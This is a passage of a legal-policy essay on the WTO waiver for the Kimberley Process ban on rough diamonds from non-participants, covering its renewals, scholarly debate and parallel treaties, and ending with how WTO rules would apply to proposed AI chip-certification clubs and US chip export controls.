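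If N succeeded where the EEC failed, the EU would only have to offer a satisfactory adjustment, perhaps a lower duty on something else that N exports. That might suit N's government, but it would not help the mine or the cutting workshop.

Paragraph 6 provides a simpler procedure. A member that believes the ban unduly harms its benefits under GATT can ask for consultations with the governments concerned. If these fail, it can take the matter to the General Council, which examines it and makes recommendations. N would not need lawyers or proof of what the EU had promised in 1994. But the General Council decides by consensus, and its members include the EU and most of the other governments that apply the ban.

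## The renewals and the trade the waiver does not cover

WTO members have extended the diamond waiver four times, most recently on 16 December 2024, and it now runs to the end of 2030. The original waiver and the first three extensions appear in two lists by WTO staff, *Waivers 1995* (2016) and *Waivers* (2019), and the latest extension appears in the WTO's *Annual Report* for 2025.

| Decision | Adopted | Runs until | Members listed |
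|---|---|---|---|
| WT/L/518 | 15 May 2003 | 31 December 2006 | 26 |
| WT/L/676 | 15 December 2006 | 31 December 2012 | 20 |
| WT/L/876 | 11 December 2012 | 31 December 2018 | 23 |
| WT/L/1039 | 26 July 2018 | 31 December 2024 | 28 |
| WT/L/1213 | 16 December 2024 | 31 December 2030 | 21 |

### How the renewals passed

The 2024 extension began as a request to the Council for Trade in Goods (G/C/W/854) and went through two revisions before the General Council adopted it. The 21 members listed under the decision probably also requested it, since the annex to the 2012 draft extension listed governments as co-sponsors, according to the WTO's *Report (2012) of the Council for Trade in Goods*. The 21 include the EU, the United States, India, Israel and South Africa, as well as both Russia and Ukraine.

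A month earlier, at the Kimberley Process's annual meeting in Dubai, Russia had blocked attempts by Ukraine, Britain and others to discuss what the war meant for the diamond trade, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024). Any of these governments could have stopped the waiver's renewal by objecting, but none did. Canada condemned the invasion at the General Council meeting that approved the renewal, but Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) contains no remark on the waiver. The dispute does not seem to have affected the renewal, perhaps because a lapse would have exposed Ukraine's and the EU's diamond laws to complaints as much as Russia's.

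Earlier extensions were just as uneventful. The WTO's minutes for December 2006 cover the request in three short paragraphs, and no delegate spoke on it. In 2012, twelve governments spoke on the request in the goods council, which forwarded it at the same meeting after Russia, Singapore, the Philippines and Venezuela had joined the sponsors.

Members do delay an extension when they stand to lose from it. At the 2006 meeting, the chairman of the goods council also reported on the EC's request to extend a waiver for its banana quota for former colonies. The waiver had expired a year earlier. As with diamonds, the EC argued that its measure was lawful and that it wanted a waiver only for legal certainty. Some members refused even to consider the request because they thought it had no legal basis. Banana exporters were competing for a large European market, whereas most of the countries that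 stood to lose much from the diamond ban had already joined the scheme. No WTO member is known to have brought a complaint against the ban.

### Who has dropped off the list

The clearest change between decisions is in the members listed. The EC and Switzerland are missing from the 2006 list but appear on the 2012 list. Their absence in 2006 would fit their view that they had never needed a waiver, although their 2003 notifications may have carried over.

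Ten members on the 2018 list are absent from the 2024 one, including Botswana, Singapore, South Korea and Sierra Leone, one of the three governments behind the original request. China has never been listed. The United Arab Emirates sponsored the first waiver but has not been listed since the 2006 extension expired. Yet it issued 15,305 of the 34,952 export certificates that the Kimberley Process (2025) counted for 2024.

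If N wanted to test the ban, it would therefore do better to sue the Emirates or Botswana than the EU. The advantage might not last long, because either country could presumably still get the waiver's cover by notifying the goods council, as Switzerland and Panama did under the 2012 extension.

### The American law that depends on the waiver

If the waiver ended, the United States' ban could end with it, while most other participants would keep their bans and lose only a defence against WTO complaints. Section 15 of the Clean Diamond Trade Act, as reproduced on the customs-law website CustomsMobile, keeps the act in force only "during those periods in which, as certified by the President to the Congress," either a WTO waiver or a Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter is in effect. The Council has never made such a decision about the Kimberley Process, so the act depends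 on the waiver.

The act became law on 25 April 2003, before the WTO had granted the waiver. On 29 July Bush certified that the waiver was in effect and would last until the end of 2006, and the American ban began the next day.

WTO members extended the waiver in December 2006, before it expired, but the next certification in the notes to the act is dated 8 October 2009. For 33 months, the only certification on record had expired. If customs officers had seized a dealer's stones in 2008, the dealer could have argued that the act was not in force. The government could have replied that section 15 does not say when the President must certify, so a later certification can cover an earlier period. President Obama's message took that approach. The White House's *Certification That a Waiver Within the Meaning of the Clean Diamond Trade* (2009) describes the waiver on its title page as having "retroactive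 effect to January 1, 2003" and lasting until the end of 2012.

Dealers may be able to make the same argument again. For the 2012 and 2018 extensions, the notes to the act cite only the WTO's decisions, not a presidential certification. American officials nevertheless treat the act as in force. In March 2025 they added Uzbekistan to the countries eligible for trade under the act, in the State Department's *List of Participating Countries and Entities in the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2025).

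### How governments cite the waiver

WTO members are supposed to notify their quantitative restrictions and cite the WTO rule that justifies each one. Several still cite the waiver, though not always carefully. The EU cites it without a decision number in the WTO's *European Union #229 (v.4)* (2024). Britain's notification of 30 September 2026, the WTO's *Royaume-Uni #6487 (v.4)* (2026), cites the waiver decision WT/L/1039, which had expired 21 months earlier. The mistake is probably harmless, because Britain is listed under the current decision. Hong Kong's problem is bigger, because it cites the waiver for its import and export bans but is on none of the five lists.

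Canada led the campaign for a waiver in 2002. On 16 December 2024, the day members renewed the waiver, Canada notified its own entry, the WTO's *Canada #5569 (v.2)* (2024), and left the space for a WTO justification blank.

Some governments also cite the waiver for more than it covers. In the WTO's *Malaysia #6472 (v.3)* (2023), Malaysia cites it for a licensing rule that applies to all its trade in rough diamonds, including trade with other participants, which the waiver does not cover. If another participant challenged the rule, Malaysia would have to show that the rule complied with GATT or fell under one of the exceptions.

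### Suspended and expelled countries

When participants expel a country, as they did the Republic of Congo in 2004, it becomes a non-participant and the waiver covers the ban on its diamonds. A suspended country is harder to classify as a participant or non-participant. Participants halted exports from the Central African Republic in May 2013, two months after rebels seized the capital, and later allowed some from approved "green zones", according to Rough&Polished's *KP fully lifts CAR diamond exports ban, admits Uzbekistan*. The country stayed on the list of participants throughout. The Kimberley Process' 2024 list marks it with an asterisk as an exception to the statement that listed participants meet the minimum requirements.

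The Central African Republic is a WTO member, so it could have complained there about the embargo. If it was still a participant, the waiver did not cover the embargo. The EU might have argued that a country that fails the minimum requirements is a non-participant even if it is still listed as a participant. But Section III(c) would then have also barred trade in the country's green-zone stones, which participants were accepting.

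The EU would have been safer relying on public morals. Rebels were fighting in the country's diamond areas, and participants had limited the embargo to the places where the danger was greatest by admitting stones from the green zones. Both facts would have helped to show that the embargo was necessary. A complaint was unlikely in any case, because the government needed the other participants' consent to get the embargo lifted.

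Venezuela shows that a country can use the waiver while other countries use it to ban trade with that country. The United Nations' *Note verbale dated 9 December 2013 from the Permanent Mission* (2013) records that Venezuela withdrew from the scheme in 2008 and suspended its trade in rough diamonds. The US State Department removed it from the list of eligible participants. Venezuela still co-sponsored the 2012 extension, which protected any ban it might apply to other non-participants but gave its own miners no right to sell to anyone.

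### Chinese Taipei

Taiwan is a WTO member, but since at least 2006 it has appeared only in the note to the Kimberley Process list, as meeting the requirements. Its diamond trade is tiny, with 24 import and 7 export certificates in 2024. The EU, however, lists Taiwan as a participant. The Council of the European Union avoided the question of statehood by opening that status to any "WTO-member or separate customs territory" that meets the requirements and notifies the scheme's Chair.

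If Chinese Taipei is a non-participant, the EU is admitting stones from one non-participant while refusing N's. This selective treatment is not the ban in Section III(c), so N could argue that the waiver does not cover it, because the waiver requires measures to be consistent with the scheme.

The EU's best answer is that a territory participates by meeting the requirements, whether or not it has a number on the list of participants. But if N's controls also met every requirement, N could claim to be a participant on the same reasoning, and the waiver would not cover a ban on its stones. The EU would then have to rely on procedure, arguing that N has not notified the Chair and that the other participants have not accepted that N qualifies, as they have for Chinese Taipei. That argument should be enough to keep the ban within the waiver. It would be less convincing under the general exceptions,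 because Chinese Taipei's position suggests that participants can trade safely with a well-regulated territory outside the formal membership.

### Russian diamonds

The EU's ban on Russian diamonds is clearly outside the waiver, because Russia is a participant and its rough stones can travel with valid certificates. The EU adopted the ban with the G7 after Russia refused to let the Kimberley Process address the war in Ukraine. The ban's stated aim is to deprive Russia of revenue for the war, according to *Kimberley Process* (2024), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). That aim is unrelated to certification, so the EU would have to defend the ban under the security exceptions, where the war gives it a strong case.

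Countries other than Russia could also complain. The World Diamond Council, an industry body, summarised the G7's statement of December 2023 as covering non-industrial diamonds "mined, processed or produced in Russia". A stone mined in Siberia and polished in India meets that description. If the EU turned it away, India could complain about losing its own export, and the waiver would be irrelevant for a second reason, since it covers only rough stones. The EU would have to connect its refusal of Indian goods to its emergency with Russia. It could plausibly do so, because Russia earns money from the rough stone wherever it is cut.

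### Whether the circumstances are still exceptional

By the end of 2030 the waiver will have covered 28 years of trade. The case for calling the circumstances exceptional weakened in November 2024, when participants lifted the embargo on the Central African Republic. That left no diamonds anywhere designated as conflict diamonds, JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* reported. A month later WTO members extended the waiver for another six years.

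A supporter could argue that few diamonds fund rebels because the controls work, so their success is no reason to drop them. This argument has some merit, as JCK also quoted the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, as finding that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural parts of the country. But the same argument could justify the ban for ever, and it shows that controls are useful without showing that the situation is exceptional.

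Members have hardly examined the question, even at the annual reviews that long waivers require. In December 2006 the General Council reviewed five waivers, but not the diamond waiver. At the same meeting, members both reviewed and extended the waivers for Cuba and for Canada's Caribbean trade preferences, so the diamond waiver's pending extension does not explain why it was not reviewed. The December 2024 agenda lists seven waivers for review and again omits the diamond waiver.

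The EU approved its position on one extension of the waiver together with items on customs codes and Cape Verde's valuation rules. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 30 November 2011* (2011) called the diamond extension "of minimal economic and trade importance to the Union", though of great relevance to its wider trade relations. It also gave an expiry date that was a year too early.

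Other waivers have lasted as long. Members granted one in 1996 for American trade with former Pacific trust territories and have repeatedly extended it, now to the end of 2026. Given that practice, a panel would be unlikely to rule that the end of the emergency has made the diamond waiver invalid. N would have a better chance if it objected in the General Council when the waiver next comes up for renewal. The other members would then have to offer it concessions to withdraw its objection, put a waiver to a vote for the first time since 1995, or let both the waiver and the American act lapse.

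## Whether a waiver was the right instrument

Governments that thought GATT's exceptions already allowed the ban had reason to oppose the waiver, because asking for one might suggest the ban was unlawful. Pauwelyn made this argument in 2003, and Feichtner answered it in 2008. They disagreed partly about the law on diamonds and partly about how the WTO should treat rules that governments make outside it.

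### The case against asking permission

Pauwelyn argued that WTO members had nothing to waive, because GATT's exceptions already allowed the ban, and that by granting a waiver they created a presumption that the ban was illegal. He argued that governments negotiating other agreements would conclude that they also needed the WTO's permission to restrict trade, or would cite WTO law as a reason to weaken the text. WTO law would then seem to rank above treaties on human rights or the environment, although international law gives them equal standing. Pauwelyn called this the WTO's "superiority complex", a phrase that Feichtner quotes and rejects.

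His premise that the exceptions allowed the ban is only partly right, because they would probably not justify excluding N if its controls matched Botswana's. Members also stated in the waiver's preamble that they were not judging the ban, to avoid implying that it was unlawful. The wording of the WTO Agreement supports this approach. Under the old GATT, members could grant waivers only in exceptional circumstances "not elsewhere provided for", which suggested that a measure already covered by an exception could not receive a waiver. Feichtner notes that Article IX:3 omits those words, so members can arguably waive a rule without first finding that a measure breaks it.

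The trade press still concluded, as Pauwelyn had feared, that the ban was illegal. IDEX Online wrote that the sanctions were designed to push countries into the scheme but that "apparently, that is not legal", and gave this as the reason for the waiver request. When Israel joined the request, IDEX Online counted it among the countries questioning the scheme's legality. But the site had called the ban illegal all along, so the request only confirmed its opinion.

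Pauwelyn's prediction about other negotiators is harder to test. When Feichtner wrote, the Kimberley Process was the only scheme outside the WTO with a waiver of this kind, and no other seems to have obtained one since. In 2013 governments adopted the Minamata Convention on mercury, which generally bars parties from importing mercury from a non-party unless the non-party certifies that the mercury does not come from prohibited sources. They did not ask the WTO for a waiver. Negotiators elsewhere may have dropped a trade ban from a draft because someone warned them about the WTO, but there would be little record of it.

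### The case for asking

Feichtner thought the ban's legality was doubtful enough that governments needed protection from complaints. Even a government that wins a case has to pay to defend it, and a complainant can use the uncertainty to extract concessions before any ruling. She thought this mattered most to developing countries, which often cannot afford to keep a measure after losing.

The waiver does not seem to explain why no government has challenged the ban at the WTO, since participants it does not cover have not faced complaints either. It mattered more to governments that worried about breaking WTO rules, above all the United States, whose diamond law depends on the waiver.

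Feichtner answers the charge that a waiver implies the WTO's superiority by arguing that it restrains the WTO. A panel applying Article XX would have to decide whether banning trade with non-participants was necessary to stop conflict diamonds. Under the waiver, the WTO leaves that judgement to the Kimberley Process, where governments, diamond companies and campaigners know the trade. She bases this argument on "horizontal subsidiarity", the principle that the institution with the most expertise and accountability on a subject should decide.

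But a body with expertise in diamonds can still treat outsiders unfairly. Pauwelyn (2003), in *How to Win a World Trade Organization Dispute*, pointed out that the waiver exempts restrictions on WTO members that have no influence over how the scheme develops. If participants tighten their rules, N has no vote on the change, and the waiver covers the ban as long as the ban remains consistent with the scheme. The waiver does give N some say over the ban, though, because N has a seat in the General Council and can oppose a renewal there.

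The waiver also spared panels from stretching Article XX to cover the ban. If a panel had upheld the ban even against a country with excellent controls, other groups of governments could have cited the ruling to justify banning trade with countries simply because they were not members of the group. Feichtner argues that when WTO members want to allow a measure that the exceptions do not properly cover, they should openly suspend the rule rather than change what the exceptions mean.

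She also hoped that requests for waivers would lead to open political debate, because delegates can discuss a scheme's fairness and effectiveness as well as the law. The diamond waiver offers little support for this hope. Members held most of the original talks informally, as she acknowledged, and they have since renewed the waiver with little discussion.

### Why a government might accept a waiver but veto a rule

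One government can block either a waiver or an authoritative interpretation, but Feichtner argues that a waiver is easier to accept because it suspends a rule for named measures and a limited time. An authoritative interpretation declares what the rule means, so governments worry about how others will use it later. A government that disliked the diamond ban might let a waiver pass but be much less willing to declare the ban lawful.

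A dispute over medicines in the same period supports her. The WTO's intellectual property agreement made it hard to export cheap generic drugs to countries that could not make their own. In June 2002 Brazil, India and other developing countries argued that an existing exception to patent rights could allow such exports. Some developing countries wanted an authoritative interpretation. Most developed members thought the exception was much narrower. In August 2003 members agreed instead on a waiver that permitted the exports under set conditions.

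Even so, the waiver only just succeeded. The United States had blocked the same text in December 2002 because it wanted to limit the diseases covered. It accepted the text eight months later, after members agreed that the General Council's chairman would read out a statement on using the system in good faith. So a government with enough at stake will veto a waiver too.

### What members could have done instead

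| Instrument | What it needs | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Three-quarters of members, in practice consensus | All members, but it protects only the governments it covers | Until a fixed date, with extensions |
| Authoritative interpretation | The same majority, after a recommendation from the goods council | All members | No end date |
| Panel ruling | A complaint, and adoption of the report | The governments in the dispute | No end date, but later panels may differ |
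| Promise not to sue | The consent of each government that makes it | Those governments only | As long as they agreed |
| Amendment | Acceptance by two-thirds of members, or by all to change Article I | Normally the members that accept it | Permanent |
| Agreement among participants | The consent of each participant | Those participants only | As long as they keep it |

Pauwelyn preferred an authoritative interpretation. He proposed that measures "regulating or prohibiting" the rough-diamond trade, if necessary to implement the scheme, should be "presumed to fall under the exception in GATT Art. XXI". This would have protected every participant without a list of names or a renewal, so the Emirates and Botswana would have had the same protection as the EU. The word "regulating" would also have covered the certificate rule between participants, which the waiver leaves out.

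His wording would have required all members to agree that refusing conflict-free diamonds from a peaceful country was a security measure. Governments that feared a rival's security claims had good reason to resist that precedent. Because the text only created a presumption, N might also have tried to rebut it by showing that its diamonds did not threaten anyone's security.

N could also have argued that the interpretation was really an amendment, which members may not adopt through an interpretation. Feichtner cites a similar challenge under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In 2001 Canada, Mexico and the United States issued a joint interpretation of NAFTA's investment rules. The next year an arbitration tribunal said that, if it had to choose, it would call the text an amendment.

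Members could instead have left the question to a panel. Pauwelyn and Schefer regretted that the waiver prevented a ruling on how far the exceptions protect human rights measures. A favourable ruling would have made it harder for negotiators elsewhere to use the WTO as an excuse for weak rules. But a panel can rule only if a member complains, and none has. If one had, the panel might have struck down the ban.

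A promise not to challenge the ban would have avoided the question of whether it was legal. Feichtner objects that an informal memorandum would not bind a panel, and that companies could still rely on WTO law in any national court that allows it. Pauwelyn argued that panels should respect a binding promise. In 1997 the EC promised India not to challenge certain import restrictions while India phased them out. When the EC later complained about Indian rules for carmakers, India cited the promise. The panel saw some merit in the argument but found that the promise did not cover the car rules, so it did not decide whether such a promise can stop a case.

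For the diamond ban, N would have to make the promise, since the other participants are not the likely complainants. It would have little reason to do so unless the participants offered something in return.

An amendment would have been permanent but slow. In December 2005, members adopted an amendment to replace the medicines waiver, but it did not have enough ratifications to take effect until January 2017. Adding an exception to Article XX would have been easier than changing Article I, but the exception would have bound only the members that accepted it, so N could have kept its right to complain by not ratifying.

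The medicines waiver did not need repeated extensions because it lasted, for each member, until the amendment took effect for that member. Feichtner doubts that this satisfied the requirement for an end date. But the General Council accepted it, and the diamond scheme's sponsors could have proposed the same combination of waiver and amendment if they had wanted a permanent solution.

### Why participants cannot set aside N's rights

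Pauwelyn also argued that governments can depart from WTO rules between themselves by making another agreement, and that a panel should then apply that agreement. He said the agreement must bind both governments in the dispute, the WTO treaty must not prohibit it, and it must not affect other countries' rights. It must also prevail over the WTO rule, for example because it is later or more specific.

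Suppose Botswana, a participant, complained that Belgium had turned away a parcel of diamonds without a certificate. The waiver would not help the EU, because it covers only trade with non-participants. The EU could reply that Botswana had agreed to the certificate rule, but Feichtner objects that the scheme's founding document is not binding. Pauwelyn's answer was that participants had at least given each other a right to apply the rules, even if they had no duty to. Feichtner doubts this too, because only a binding agreement could create such a right.

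Some disputes between participants would be harder still. If the EU refused certified diamonds because it thought the exporting government was breaking the scheme's rules, a panel would have to decide whether that government had broken them before it could accept the EU's defence. Pauwelyn was wary of giving panels that task. He suggested that if the defence was serious, a panel could decline to hear the case and let the governments settle their dispute over the scheme first.

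None of this helps the EU against N. The EU owes most-favoured-nation treatment to each WTO member separately, so Botswana can give up only its own right to that treatment. Even if participants turned the Kimberley Process into a binding treaty, N would still have its GATT rights. Pauwelyn accepts this limit, which also appears in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Participants therefore need a GATT exception, N's consent or a decision under the WTO's procedures to exclude N lawfully. This weakens Pauwelyn's objection that the waiver made participants ask the WTO for permission. If the exceptions do not cover the ban, the participants cannot authorise it themselves, but N has agreed that other members may suspend its rights through the WTO.

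The Appellate Body later took a narrower view than Pauwelyn, even of agreements between the disputing governments. In 2015 it ruled on Guatemala's complaint about Peru's extra duties on certain farm imports. Peru argued that a free-trade agreement between the two countries, which was not yet in force, allowed the duties. The Appellate Body held that the WTO's own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements take priority over the Vienna Convention's general rule on side agreements. *A framework for WTO reform* (Pauwelyn, 2026) still argues that the WTO should accept side agreements that leave third parties' rights intact.

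### Two treaties that did without a waiver

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-parties much as the Kimberley Process does. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the first group of these chemicals from non-parties in 1990. A later amendment required them to stop exporting those chemicals to non-parties in 1993. But Article 4(8) allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the protocol's controls and has reported its data. The parties exempted Colombia in this way in 1992, a year before it joined.

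Under a clause like Article 4(8), N could sell its diamonds if it proved that its controls were good enough, which Section III(c) does not allow. Such a clause would also remove the strongest objection to the diamond ban under the chapeau.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators consulted an official from the GATT secretariat, who thought Article XX might cover the protocol's trade restrictions but explained that, if anyone complained, GATT's members would have to decide. The negotiators went ahead without a waiver. They had a stronger case under Article XX than the Kimberley Process has, because the restricted chemicals damage the ozone layer that protects every country, whoever produces them, while a rough diamond causes harm only if the seller spends the money on war.

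The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), signed in 1973, is more flexible towards non-parties. It requires permits for trade in listed animals and plants, but Article X lets a party accept "comparable documentation" from a non-party's authorities. If N were outside CITES and exported crocodile skins, its officials could issue their own papers, which Belgium could accept or refuse. CITES preserves obligations under treaties on other aspects of trade but does not mention GATT, so a party defending a refusal would have to rely on GATT's exceptions.

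No government has brought a GATT or WTO complaint against either treaty's rules on non-parties. Even countries under CITES sanctions have preferred to comply. In 1991 the CITES standing committee recommended that parties stop wildlife trade with Thailand, which belonged to both CITES and GATT. Thailand passed a new wildlife law, and the committee withdrew the recommendation the next year. *US–Shrimp* involved turtles that CITES protects, but the complainants challenged an American ban on importing shrimp, which CITES did not require.

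This history shows that governments can restrict trade with outsiders for decades without a waiver or a complaint. It is much weaker evidence that the restrictions are lawful, because countries had other reasons not to complain. In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's parties agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. China joined the protocol the next year, and India and South Korea joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined, so none was left outside to complain about the original ban. *Arrested norm development* (Lamp 2025) also explains that until 1995 a government that lost a GATT case could block the ruling.

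The next test could come in 2033, when the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties is due to extend to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The ban will apply to countries that have not accepted the protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment, unless the parties exempt them under Article 4(8).

WTO members have also avoided setting a general rule on the matter. In 2001 they agreed to negotiate on how WTO rules apply to trade measures in environmental treaties, but they limited the talks to how those rules apply between countries that had joined the treaty concerned. They added that the talks must not prejudice the rights of non-parties. Canada, Mexico and the United States had gone further in NAFTA, which gave specific trade obligations in CITES and the Montreal Protocol priority over its own rules. That clause bound only those three countries and did not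 change their GATT obligations to others.

### Waivers and interpretations in 2025 and 2026

WTO members have still not adopted an authoritative interpretation. Lamp attributes this partly to the rules for adopting one. A 1991 draft of the WTO Agreement simply gave members the power to interpret it, but the final text added the three-quarters majority and other hurdles. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator at the time, recalled that the United States wanted to stop developing countries from using WTO decisions to undo the agreements, and that the procedures were meant to be unusable.

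Lamp also describes how members habitually expect a government that wants an interpretation to make concessions for it, even if the interpretation would only restore what they had originally agreed. If Canada had asked for Pauwelyn's text in 2002, other governments could have demanded something in return. They could do the same with a waiver, but Feichtner thought that a waiver's time limit, conditions and possible compensation would make agreement easier.

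Some members now want to use interpretations more. A draft reform text that the WTO published in February 2024 would create a working group to discuss panels' legal reasoning and suggest interpretations to the General Council. The United States wants an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions, although Stoler says that country helped make the procedure unusable. Its proposal needs support from governments that benefit from the current reading. Feichtner expected general rules to face the same difficulty.

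Consensus has become much harder to reach. In a 2026 paper, Pauwelyn writes that vetoes are now "cheap" because members trust each other little and block decisions routinely. He would keep consensus but require a government that vetoes a decision to explain in writing which vital interest is at stake. He also suggests reviving the possibility of a vote, starting with internal matters, because even the threat of one could encourage compromise.

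If members extended these ideas to waivers, a government that opposed the diamond waiver in 2030 would have to explain its objection and might face a vote. That would protect the ban from a veto over an unrelated quarrel, but N could no longer be sure of blocking a decision that takes away its right to complain. Pauwelyn warns against imposing new obligations on a member against its will, and although a waiver imposes no new obligation on N, N would lose the same sales.

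Feichtner had proposed a different safeguard in 2008. The General Council could adopt criteria for deciding which outside schemes deserve a waiver, using a power that members had never used. The criteria could, for example, require a scheme to recognise equivalent controls in countries that have not joined. The Montreal Protocol would meet that condition through Article 4(8), but the Kimberley Process would have to change Section III(c) to meet it.

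## Which trade rules a certified-chip or certified-compute club would meet

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) include a ban much like the one that keeps N's diamonds out of Antwerp, but for computer chips. Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and a handful of countries control the supply. Those countries could allow chip sales only to countries that follow agreed safety rules. They could also restrict who rents the chips over the internet, since many AI developers rent computing power ("compute") instead of owning it.

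### Who has proposed such clubs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they regulate AI. Participating countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. To be certified, a country might have to write both restrictions into its own law. The plan closely resembles the Kimberley Process.

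*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check how each country regulates AI, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Members would start with a registry of chips, then add audits and hardware security features, and finally withhold chips from countries outside the scheme. A country that later complied could ask members to reconsider.

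Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a treaty, with the United States and China as its leading members. Under Article VI, officials would by default approve AI chip sales between members and deny sales to anyone else. Sales of many ordinary chips to non-members would also need authorisation. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but the drafters note that members could ban this too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a looser version, with a shared list of restricted countries and licences issued by an international authority.

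In an appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that the controls are at first sight compatible with WTO law and would probably pass a necessity test if they reduced the risks from AI. But their argument relies mainly on the exceptions in WTO treaties, and they do not work out which obligations the controls would break. A government needs to know this before it can choose an exception or draft a waiver. Belfield's list of drawbacks covers smuggling, an unfair hierarchy and tension with China, but not trade complaints. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear, chemical-weapons and Cold War controls as precedents for their chip article, but no WTO rule.

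### American chip controls

The United States already restricts chip exports by country. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited sales of advanced chips to China. On 13 January 2025 it announced a licence requirement for exports of such chips worldwide. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the requirement in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

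*Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) describes the three tiers into which the rule sorted countries. Eighteen close allies could buy chips without a licence. Twenty-three countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, faced a presumption that licences would be denied. Every other country could receive computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between 2025 and 2027 before further licence requirements applied. A government in this last group could double its country's limit by agreeing to align its export controls with American standards.

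The middle tier's cap was a quota that did not apply to the allies, so it raised problems under GATT Articles XI:1 and XIII:1. The offer to double the cap for countries that changed their policies resembles Belgium's tax exemption for countries with qualifying family allowances. Middle-tier countries in the WTO could have filed a complaint there, although the United States could have blocked the outcome by appealing. Völkerrechtsblog therefore goes too far in arguing that middle-tier countries had no international forum in which to contest their place.

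BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the tiered rule, but it formally removed most of it only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the meantime it issued narrower rules, and in January 2026 it agreed to consider some chip sales to China case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register include a laboratory test of every shipment and a list of remote users linked to China and seven other places. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they also need a licence to sell to a Chinese-owned company outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

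The November 2026 rule extends these controls to rented computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting the same chips in third countries.

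### China's complaint at the WTO

China challenged the American controls on 12 December 2022, in WTO dispute DS615. The request covers chips, supercomputer parts, chipmaking equipment and related services, according to USTR, the US trade office. China relies on GATT, the services agreement, and the agreements on investment measures and intellectual property. It has expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025.

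*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes China's case. China says that the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international control regimes, and that traders may have to go through up to 29 steps to comply. In its latest filing, China adds that American officials presume approval for some exports to other countries. This is useful evidence of discrimination because Chinese buyers usually face a policy of denial.

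The case had not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote. A complainant can normally request a panel after 60 days of talks, so China could have done so since February 2023. China may doubt the value of a ruling that the United States could block by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal, but it accepted that risk in the dispute over American tax credits. China also restricts exports on security grounds, notably of rare earths, and may not want a panel to examine such measures.

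Jaffe calls it a "surprisingly close call" whether the American controls breach Articles I and XI, partly because GATT and WTO bodies have never found that security-based export controls breach them. But Article XI:1 expressly covers exports, including those that need a licence. There are no such rulings probably more because governments are reluctant to litigate over security than because of any gap in the text. When Taiwan asked to join the talks over DS615, citing its 26 per cent share of global semiconductor revenue, USTR replied with a reservation about national security. Such a reservation concerns the defence for the controls rather than whether they restrict trade.

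### If the club certifies chips

Suppose 20 WTO members form a club. One member, M, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and another, B, buys them for its data centres. Country Q belongs to the WTO but not to the club. It has a small chipmaker that wants to sell to the club's members, a data-centre operator that wants to buy M's chips, and a software company that rents computing power in M.

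The club's members could let anyone trade an advanced chip that has an approved verification feature, whatever the chip's origin or destination, and ban trade in advanced chips without one. The feature might confirm the chip's location. In the method Belfield describes, a computer sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply, which takes longer if someone has moved the chip far from where it should be.

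This rule is the easiest to reconcile with equal treatment. Q's chipmaker can add the feature and sell to M on the same terms as a chipmaker in B, even if Q's government never joins. N's mine has no such option, however well it is run. If M bans the sale of unapproved chips at home, it can also defend its import rule as an internal regulation under GATT Article III. Kimberley Process participants did not ban domestic sales of uncertified diamonds.

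The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) would also apply, since a verification feature is a characteristic of the product. M would have to treat imported chips equally, restrict trade no more than its aim required, and give Q's chipmaker fair access to testing. If only laboratories in member countries could approve chips, and they refused to test Q's, the rule would have the same fault that the 1981 panel found in the European beef levy.

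Export restrictions are harder to reconcile with GATT. If Q's data-centre operator orders chips without the feature and M refuses to let them be shipped, M restricts exports under Article XI:1, even though it refuses every other country too. GATT's note on internal regulations applies only to imports. M could try the exemption for marketing standards in Article XI:2(b), and would have a better argument than the EU had for diamonds because the chip standard concerns the product itself. But that provision refers to "commodities", and a panel might not extend it to AI chips. Still, Q could not complain of discrimination, and its operator could order chips with the feature.

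Much depends on what the feature does. Belfield also describes "remote enforcement", in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving signed approvals. If the club sent approvals only to users in member countries, Q's operator could buy the chip but not use it. A panel could well find that this discriminates in effect, as the Appellate Body found with the EU's exception for indigenous seal hunts.

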